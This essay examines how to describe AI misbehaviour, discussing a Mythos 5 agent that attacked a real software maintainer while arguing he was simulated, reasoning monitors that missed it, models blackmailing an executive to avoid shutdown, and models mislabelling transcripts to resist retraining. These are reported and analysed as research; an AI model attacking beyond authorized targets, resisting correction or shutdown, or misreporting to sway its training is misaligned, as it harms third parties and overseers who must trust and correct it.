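Unlike the lawnmower, Mythos 5 sometimes wrote about a risk before taking it. In one replay, it considered hiding instructions in a public discussion, noted that a real user was active there, wrote "careful", and then presumed that the situation was staged. If written reasoning like this reflects awareness of a risk, and isn't only the kind of remark people make when describing a risky plan, the conduct comes close to the legal meaning as well.

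According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped once they had begun. The reduction is some evidence that recognizing a risk, as shown in the models' remarks, affected what they did, though whatever made a model mention harm might also have made it less likely to attack.

Human recklessness doesn't explain another pattern in the replays very well. The 16 clarifications included a statement that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets. That statement stopped the agent in none of 25 attempts, while a direct order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25. A reckless person might obey a direct order, but would normally also understand that "these people are not authorized targets" means not to attack them. The results fit a model that has learned to follow instructions more reliably than it works out what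 the facts require.

### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which someone who wants to do something finds bad reasons for thinking it is all right. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by AISI, partly from a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger. This argument assumes that the exercise required the attack.

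The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also used more of them as the attack went on, although the evidence it saw mostly indicated that the maintainer was real.

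Each mistake can be small. Suppose that a model begins by giving a 10% chance that the maintainer is simulated, so the odds are 1 to 9. It then finds four clues that are really just as likely with a real maintainer, but treats each as three times likelier with a simulated one. The odds become

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

or 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance. Four worthless clues have made the model confident of something false.

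The invalid arguments all concluded that the maintainer was simulated, which is less surprising than it sounds. The maintainer was real, so the researchers would seldom have judged an argument for that conclusion invalid, even if it was weak. A test for bias would also need cases where the target was simulated, to see whether the model then made bad arguments that it was real. The increase during the attack is harder to explain this way.

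Anthropic reports similar evidence from the PyPI incident. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands one at a time, without the history of the task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. They were much more likely to reach that conclusion than the agent had been. But the difference can't all be bias, because the copies also lacked the context of an exercise, which had given the agent some reason to expect simulated targets.

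The model's arguments could also be explained without intent, by its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once a model has written that the maintainer is a persona, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues, and later sentences tend to agree with earlier ones. This explains why the arguments accumulate as the attack goes on. It explains less well why the model first settled on a convenient conclusion, unless training had made that conclusion more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues put "motivations" in quotation marks. They think the bias probably favours completing assigned tasks, but say this is difficult to analyse.

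The habit makes agents harder to supervise, whatever its cause. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack. The monitors also accepted the model's arguments that it was in a simulation.

### Whether the set-up or the training was to blame

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees, accepting that its own choices helped make the behaviour possible. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

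The set-up explains why the attack could reach a real person, but not why Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated scenarios and Opus 5.5 in none, since both had the same exercises and neither had its safeguards. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the incident either. AISI found that in some runs the agent went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. Constantin quotes Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", which places at least part of the blame on the model it had trained.

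Järviniemi and colleagues suggest how training could have produced such a model. Suppose a model attempts a difficult exercise 100 times during training. In 50 attempts, it decides that the only remaining route is off limits, stops, and gets no reward. In the other 50, it decides that the route must be part of the exercise, and 5 of these attempts succeed. Training then reinforces those 5 attempts, including the model's reason for thinking the route was allowed, whether or not that reason was good.

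Training exercises usually take place in simulated networks, so concluding that a target was simulated would usually have been correct as well as useful. Mythos 5 may therefore resemble the agent that always found its coin at the end of the level. The habit of assuming that targets were simulated would have been harmless in training and become dangerous only when the target was real.

The researchers call their evidence for this "relatively indirect". They saw only the finished model and lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it. Much of what they know comes from the model's reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. They also didn't train a model with different rewards to see whether the habit disappeared.

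Anthropic has that information, and its published findings only partly support the hypothesis. In its September assessment, it looked for the source of the biased reasoning behind the PyPI attack and couldn't identify a single cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If task rewards had been steadily strengthening the habit, these examples should have become more common as training went on, but they didn't. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct did make biased reasoning rarer. So the mix of training seems to matter, though nobody has shown that rewards for finishing tasks created the problem.

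Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this sort of conduct and still can't. Because it has appeared at several companies, he thinks it may be hard to eliminate rather than a quirk of one company's training. The low rates for the latest Claude models are a reason for some optimism, but Anthropic's tests in September were less encouraging. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

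## Whether to write that an AI "wants" something

Anthropic called the July attack dishonest, and AISI's researchers wrote of motivated reasoning. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, advises journalists against such language. On 23 September 2026 it posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers not to give them human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces the post and indignant replies from people who work for AI companies.

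AP has given advice of this kind since August 2023. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* reports that the first guidance also asked journalists to remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. An earlier entry, reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI*, said that the systems "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can give the impression that they do. The 2026 post adds wanting and understanding to that list. This goes further because, on Dennett's view, for example, a chess program that feels nothing can still want to protect its queen.

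According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, AP also tells journalists to "explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it", and whom it could affect instead. AP has trouble following this advice itself. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that AP's new entry on AI agents describes them as designed to "act autonomously" on someone's behalf, and it is hard to explain acting on someone's behalf without mentioning a purpose.

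People who advise against writing that an AI "wants" something usually make three claims: that such words are false of AI systems, that they mislead readers, and that they shift blame away from companies. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another isn't. For example, a forecaster who says that a storm can't make up its mind says something false but misleads nobody. "The dog wanted to bite him" may be true and still distract readers from the owner who let the dog off its lead.

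### Whether the words mislead readers

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) connects the worry to the *Eliza effect*, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with empathy although it only matched patterns in what they typed. People who think a chatbot understands them may confide in it or trust it too much. Brookings points to evidence that realistic voices, names and emotional replies increase trust. But those are features of a product's design, and a verb like "wants" in a newspaper may have a much weaker effect.

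Critics also disagree about how human terms mislead readers. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, worries that they exaggerate the threat from AI. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complain in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that such terms exaggerate AI's abilities and so help companies sell it. They wrote in January that AI was not nearly as capable as the industry claimed, but that is harder to defend given the proofs that AI systems found later in the year.

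Some descriptions do claim far too much. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the rise and fall of three secret "AI civilizations". He was describing an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading", though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. A civilization has institutions and a culture. One could agree with Seth about the civilizations and still accept the much smaller claim that the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems.

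Journalists may also use mental words less than their critics suppose. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" followed by verbs such as "needs", "knows" and "understands". Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that such pairings were less common than the researchers had expected, and that many did not humanize AI. "AI needs", for example, can begin a sentence about electricity. Mackiewicz concludes that strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake because the same verb can mean different things.

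The finding is reassuring about those verbs, but it leaves out much of what critics object to. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji list headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" and "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". Each implies a motive, but a search for verbs of thinking, such as "knows" or "wants", would probably miss both.

### The blackmail experiment, described twice

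In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers each handled email for an invented company. In the best-known version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, and that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to prevent the shutdown.

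Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The Jerusalem Post reports that models were most likely to behave this way when they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals. In a variant where researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was a test.

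*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses how Anthropic later changed its safety training. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company wrote stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments behave well and explain their reasons. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. That is a real improvement, but Anthropic aimed the stories at predicaments like those in the test, so the score is weaker evidence of how Claude behaves in other predicaments.

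Here is one way to describe the original result using words for goals. Claude read the company's emails and discovered that an executive was about to replace it. It wanted to keep running, so it looked for something to use against him, found out about his affair, and threatened to expose him unless he called off the replacement.

Without words like "wants", the description might read: Researchers gave Claude a prompt containing invented emails about a plan to replace it and about an executive's affair. In 96% of runs, Claude generated an email to the executive stating that other people would receive details of the affair if the replacement went ahead.

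The description without goals is accurate, and it mentions the researchers, whom the other version leaves out. But readers can't tell from it why the affair and the replacement appear in the same email, or what Claude would probably have written if the executive had already changed his mind. Someone who thinks Claude was trying to prevent its replacement can answer both questions. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI* (Blog of the APA, 2024) notes that words such as "know" and "infer" help people anticipate what a chatbot will do and describe its errors, even if they don't mean the words literally. The description without goals also can't use "threatened" or "blackmail", because people make threats to get something.

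The mistake in the version with goals is the sentence "It wanted to keep running". The emails gave Claude at least two possible reasons to prevent the replacement: to keep itself running and to protect the goal in its instructions. Or it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine under threat. In one condition, similar to Ward and colleagues' test, the replacement would pursue the same goal. Many models still blackmailed the executive, so protecting the assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. They could still have been trying to survive or continuing a familiar story.

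A better description, which combines the two, is that Anthropic's researchers built a test in which blackmail was almost the only way for Claude to avoid replacement, and that in 96% of runs Claude tried to prevent its replacement by threatening to reveal the executive's affair. This includes the purpose that explains the email and leaves open why Claude had it.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend wording that gives agency to people rather than systems. They admit that the results can be clunky, but don't think this is necessarily bad, since it makes people stop and think. Such wording can also be longer, which makes it harder to fit in a headline.

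### What ape-language research got wrong

Researchers have overinterpreted striking behaviour before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, which her trainers took for a new compound word. She may just have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace hoped to show, through his project with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, that apes could form sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made, and that Nim's longer strings of signs added little except repetition.

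In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compare this episode with research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They argue that these studies rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, rarely explain what would count as scheming, and describe their results in stronger terms than the evidence supports. For instance, researchers might write that a model "pretended" to agree when they have shown only that it gave different answers in two situations.

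A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how anecdotes can mislead. The model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, that it had a vision impairment and so needed help with a test meant to keep robots out. Many retellings leave out how much the researchers had helped, for example by suggesting TaskRabbit. The story is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of such a plan unaided.

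The criticism applies less to the blackmail experiment, which counted outcomes over many runs and varied the conditions. Someone who studies scheming could also reply that safety testing often looks for a single failure. An engineer who finds one way to make a reactor overheat doesn't need to show that it happens often. That is a fair reason to publish striking cases, but a single transcript shows only that the behaviour can occur, not whether the model had a hidden goal.

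AI researchers also have some advantages over those who studied apes. They can erase a model's memory of a test and repeat it a hundred times with one detail changed, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim's sign lessons. AISI used this approach in 2026 when it replayed the July attack with added clarifications.

### A controlled test of a model's motives

Anthropic researchers Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also ran a controlled test for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, their follow-up to the blackmail study. They gave models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The model under test had to label each transcript by whether the Claude model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

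The researchers varied what they told the model about how the labels would be used. In one condition, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so the right label would make refusals rarer. In the reversed condition, the wrong label would have that effect. They also tried a stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline. The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 90 attempts per condition.

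| Stated effect of the labels | Other changes to the prompt | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The right label makes refusals rarer | None | 85.6% |
| No stated effect | None | 27.8% |
| The wrong label makes refusals rarer | None | 16.7% |
| The right label makes refusals rarer | Stricter definition | 6.7% |
| The right label makes refusals rarer | Option to decline | 4.4% |

The transcripts and the right answers were the same throughout, so the stated effect must have changed the labels. The pattern was even stronger in Claude Opus 4.8, where 74.4% of labels were wrong when the right one would make refusals rarer, compared with 3.3% in the reversed condition.

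This is better evidence of an acquired goal than the blackmail is. The assigned task was only to label transcripts, so something else made the models favour whichever label would protect refusals. The stricter definition made it much harder to call a refusal compliant, and under it Mythos Preview gave no usable label 75.6% of the time, usually because it declined to. Declining also keeps the refusal from becoming a negative example, so the model seems to have switched to another way of getting the same result. But Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time under the stricter definition, so it wasn't very persistent in protecting whatever it had been protecting.

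Claude may only have been writing what a principled AI character would write when someone tried to train away its principles, but that character would then have a goal, and the labels would still be wrong. The researchers chose transcripts about matters Claude models tend to care about, so the much lower rates for other companies' models, between about 1% and 14%, don't show that those models would always label honestly.

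Lynch and colleagues write that a model in such cases "pursues its own motivation", the sort of phrase AP discourages. They have a practical reason for using it. In another of their tests, models helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model had missed the harm or recognized it and carried on. Developers could help a model that missed the harm by teaching it to spot fraud, but that wouldn't help if the model had already spotted it. It would be hard to explain this difference without words such as "recognized".

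### Arguments that models want nothing

*Deflationists* hold that it is a mistake to ascribe beliefs, desires or intentions to language models. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give the most common argument for this view, that a language model calculates which words are likely to come next and so cannot understand or intend anything.

A true account of a mechanism sometimes rules out a mental explanation, but not always. Describing the hormones behind a man's anger doesn't show that he isn't angry. But a mechanical explanation did show that Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof in the early 1900s, couldn't do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw the questioner's posture change, and that he failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst's explanation correctly predicted failures that a horse who could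 do arithmetic wouldn't have had.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, examines this kind of argument and concludes that alternative explanations of a model's behaviour can weaken the case for a particular mental state, but don't conclusively rule out all mental states. That seems right. The account of likely text predicted GPT-4's failures with ciphers in detail, which is a good reason not to say that the model was carefully working through the alphabet. But the claim that a model only predicts words doesn't predict that Mythos Preview will change its label when the stated effect changes, unless one adds that the likely words are those of somebody who wants to protect refusals.

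Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, by Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, recalls a more careful warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anybody can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. This is excellent advice, and it leaves open the possibility that people will be convinced. If researchers found an internal state in Mythos Preview that represented future models refusing, and suppressing it made the labels accurate, they could call that state G0034 and readers would still have good reason to think it was a goal.

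Another argument starts from chatbots' inconsistent answers. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe how the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok. When users asked Grok why, it gave them different explanations. Elon Musk then wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", using a mental word as almost anyone would. The varying answers are good evidence that Grok had no belief about the reason, just as three different dates suggested that DeepSeek's chatbot had no belief about Kalai's birthday.

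That doesn't extend to everything a model says or does. Grzankowski and his co-authors argue that failures to generalize can undermine particular ascriptions without settling whether models have any mental states. People are inconsistent too. Patients are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, and nobody concludes that they don't care about dying. The test of a supposed goal is how much of the behaviour it predicts. A wish to protect refusals predicted most of Mythos Preview's labels, while no single belief predicted Grok's explanations.

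Deflationists can also argue that sampling isn't choosing. A model draws each token at random, so whether Claude wrote the blackmail email came down to chance. But chance had little to do with it. Suppose that the email was 200 tokens long and that each draw had a 1% chance of turning it into something harmless for good. Then only

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13% of the emails would have ended up as threats. For 96% to do so, the chance at each token would have to be about 0.02%. The draws would therefore change the wording from run to run but hardly ever the outcome.

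This stability shows that the random draws can't be what rules out a goal, though it doesn't prove that Claude had one, since a model reciting a famous poem is just as stable. An operator can also switch the random draws off, and nobody thinks that doing so would give desires to a system that had none. The argument from randomness is stronger when a model acts one way about half the time, because the same internal state then leads to both actions, and there may be no fact about which one the model intended.

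### Separating the four verbs

The replies to AP's post are mostly about whether its statement is true. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI disagreed with AP just as confidently, writing that AIs "clearly think and understand". He argued that any definition of thinking must be flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, the famous mathematical problems that include the Navier–Stokes question.

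Ball's argument is fairly persuasive about thinking and somewhat less so about understanding. It has no bearing on wanting or feeling, because a system could solve any mathematical problem it was given without caring whether it got the answer or feeling anything when it did.

Grzankowski and his co-authors make a similar distinction. They think the way people ordinarily talk gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to say that language models know, believe and want things, provided these words are understood in an undemanding sense. They urge more caution about consciousness. On theories that define a desire by what it does, something in a model could count as a desire if it represented an outcome and made the model act to bring that outcome about. Feeling a longing for the outcome would require something more, and neither the labels nor the blackmail is evidence of that.

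AP's sentence therefore combines claims that deserve different answers. Its advice about feelings is sensible, because readers will take "Claude was afraid of being shut down" as a report of fear, and nobody has good evidence that Claude felt any. But experiments can test the claim that "Claude tried to prevent the shutdown". "Want" can mean either a feeling or just an aim, and a writer can usually avoid the ambiguity by using "tried to" or "acted to" instead.

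Shevlin, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, made a different objection to AP's post. He pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving, and argued that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. That is true, but a cinema audience knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, whereas readers of a news story about Claude may not know how literally to take such words.

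### Holding the makers responsible

Even a true statement about a model's aims could help its maker avoid criticism, so the objection that mental words shift blame is partly independent of whether those words are accurate. In an interview for Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Garance Burke, who led the work on AP's first AI guidance, advised journalists to concentrate on the people who develop and supervise these systems. Brookings is especially concerned about laws that refer to an AI system "making" a decision, when people chose its data, its objective and how to use its output. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with wording that names the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it must meet.

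This is good advice for legislation, which must assign duties to someone who can carry them out. For the systems themselves, Brookings recommends verbs such as "classify", "rank" and "optimize". "Optimize" is a slightly surprising choice, because it means steering towards whatever scores highest, which is close to what many people mean by pursuing a goal.

Saying that something has goals doesn't make it responsible, however. A toddler who pushes over a vase to reach a biscuit has a goal, but the parents still pay for the vase. A dog may want to bite someone, but its owner pays for the injury. Even when an employee is fully responsible, the law often makes the employer pay as well, so blaming one party doesn't have to excuse another.

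In the Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli gives an example that supports this better than it supports her own conclusion. A child in her family got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi on holiday without being told the password, because the child had learned on an earlier trip that it was a surname and room number. Navaroli says the child hadn't gone rogue, and had only good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". But the motivation explains why the child tried the password, and mentioning it doesn't excuse the hotel for choosing such a weak one.

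Knowing about a system's goals can even make its maker more responsible. An owner who knows that a dog tries to bite strangers has less excuse for letting it loose than an owner who had no reason to expect a bite. Similarly, a company whose tests show that its model will blackmail people to avoid replacement can hardly claim to be surprised if the model does so after release. Writing that the model "generated an unexpected output" would give the company a better excuse.

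Readers might still blame companies less when a story is about what an AI tried to do. Researchers could test this by giving two groups different versions of the blackmail story and asking how much they blame Anthropic. Until somebody does, it is safest to mention the people and the system's aim in the same sentence. A sentence about the July attack might read, "AISI told the agent to find a flag, gave it internet access and switched off its safeguards, and the agent tried to reach the flag by getting malicious code into a stranger's project."

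The wording probably does the most harm when a chatbot's own account replaces an investigation. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it became manic and delusional. ChatGPT replied at length that it had failed him by encouraging his thinking. A headline saying that ChatGPT "admitted" its failure would treat this reply as testimony, although the model could have written much the same reply whatever the cause. OpenAI has records of how it trained the model and what it tested before release, so a reporter who wants to know what went wrong should ask the company.
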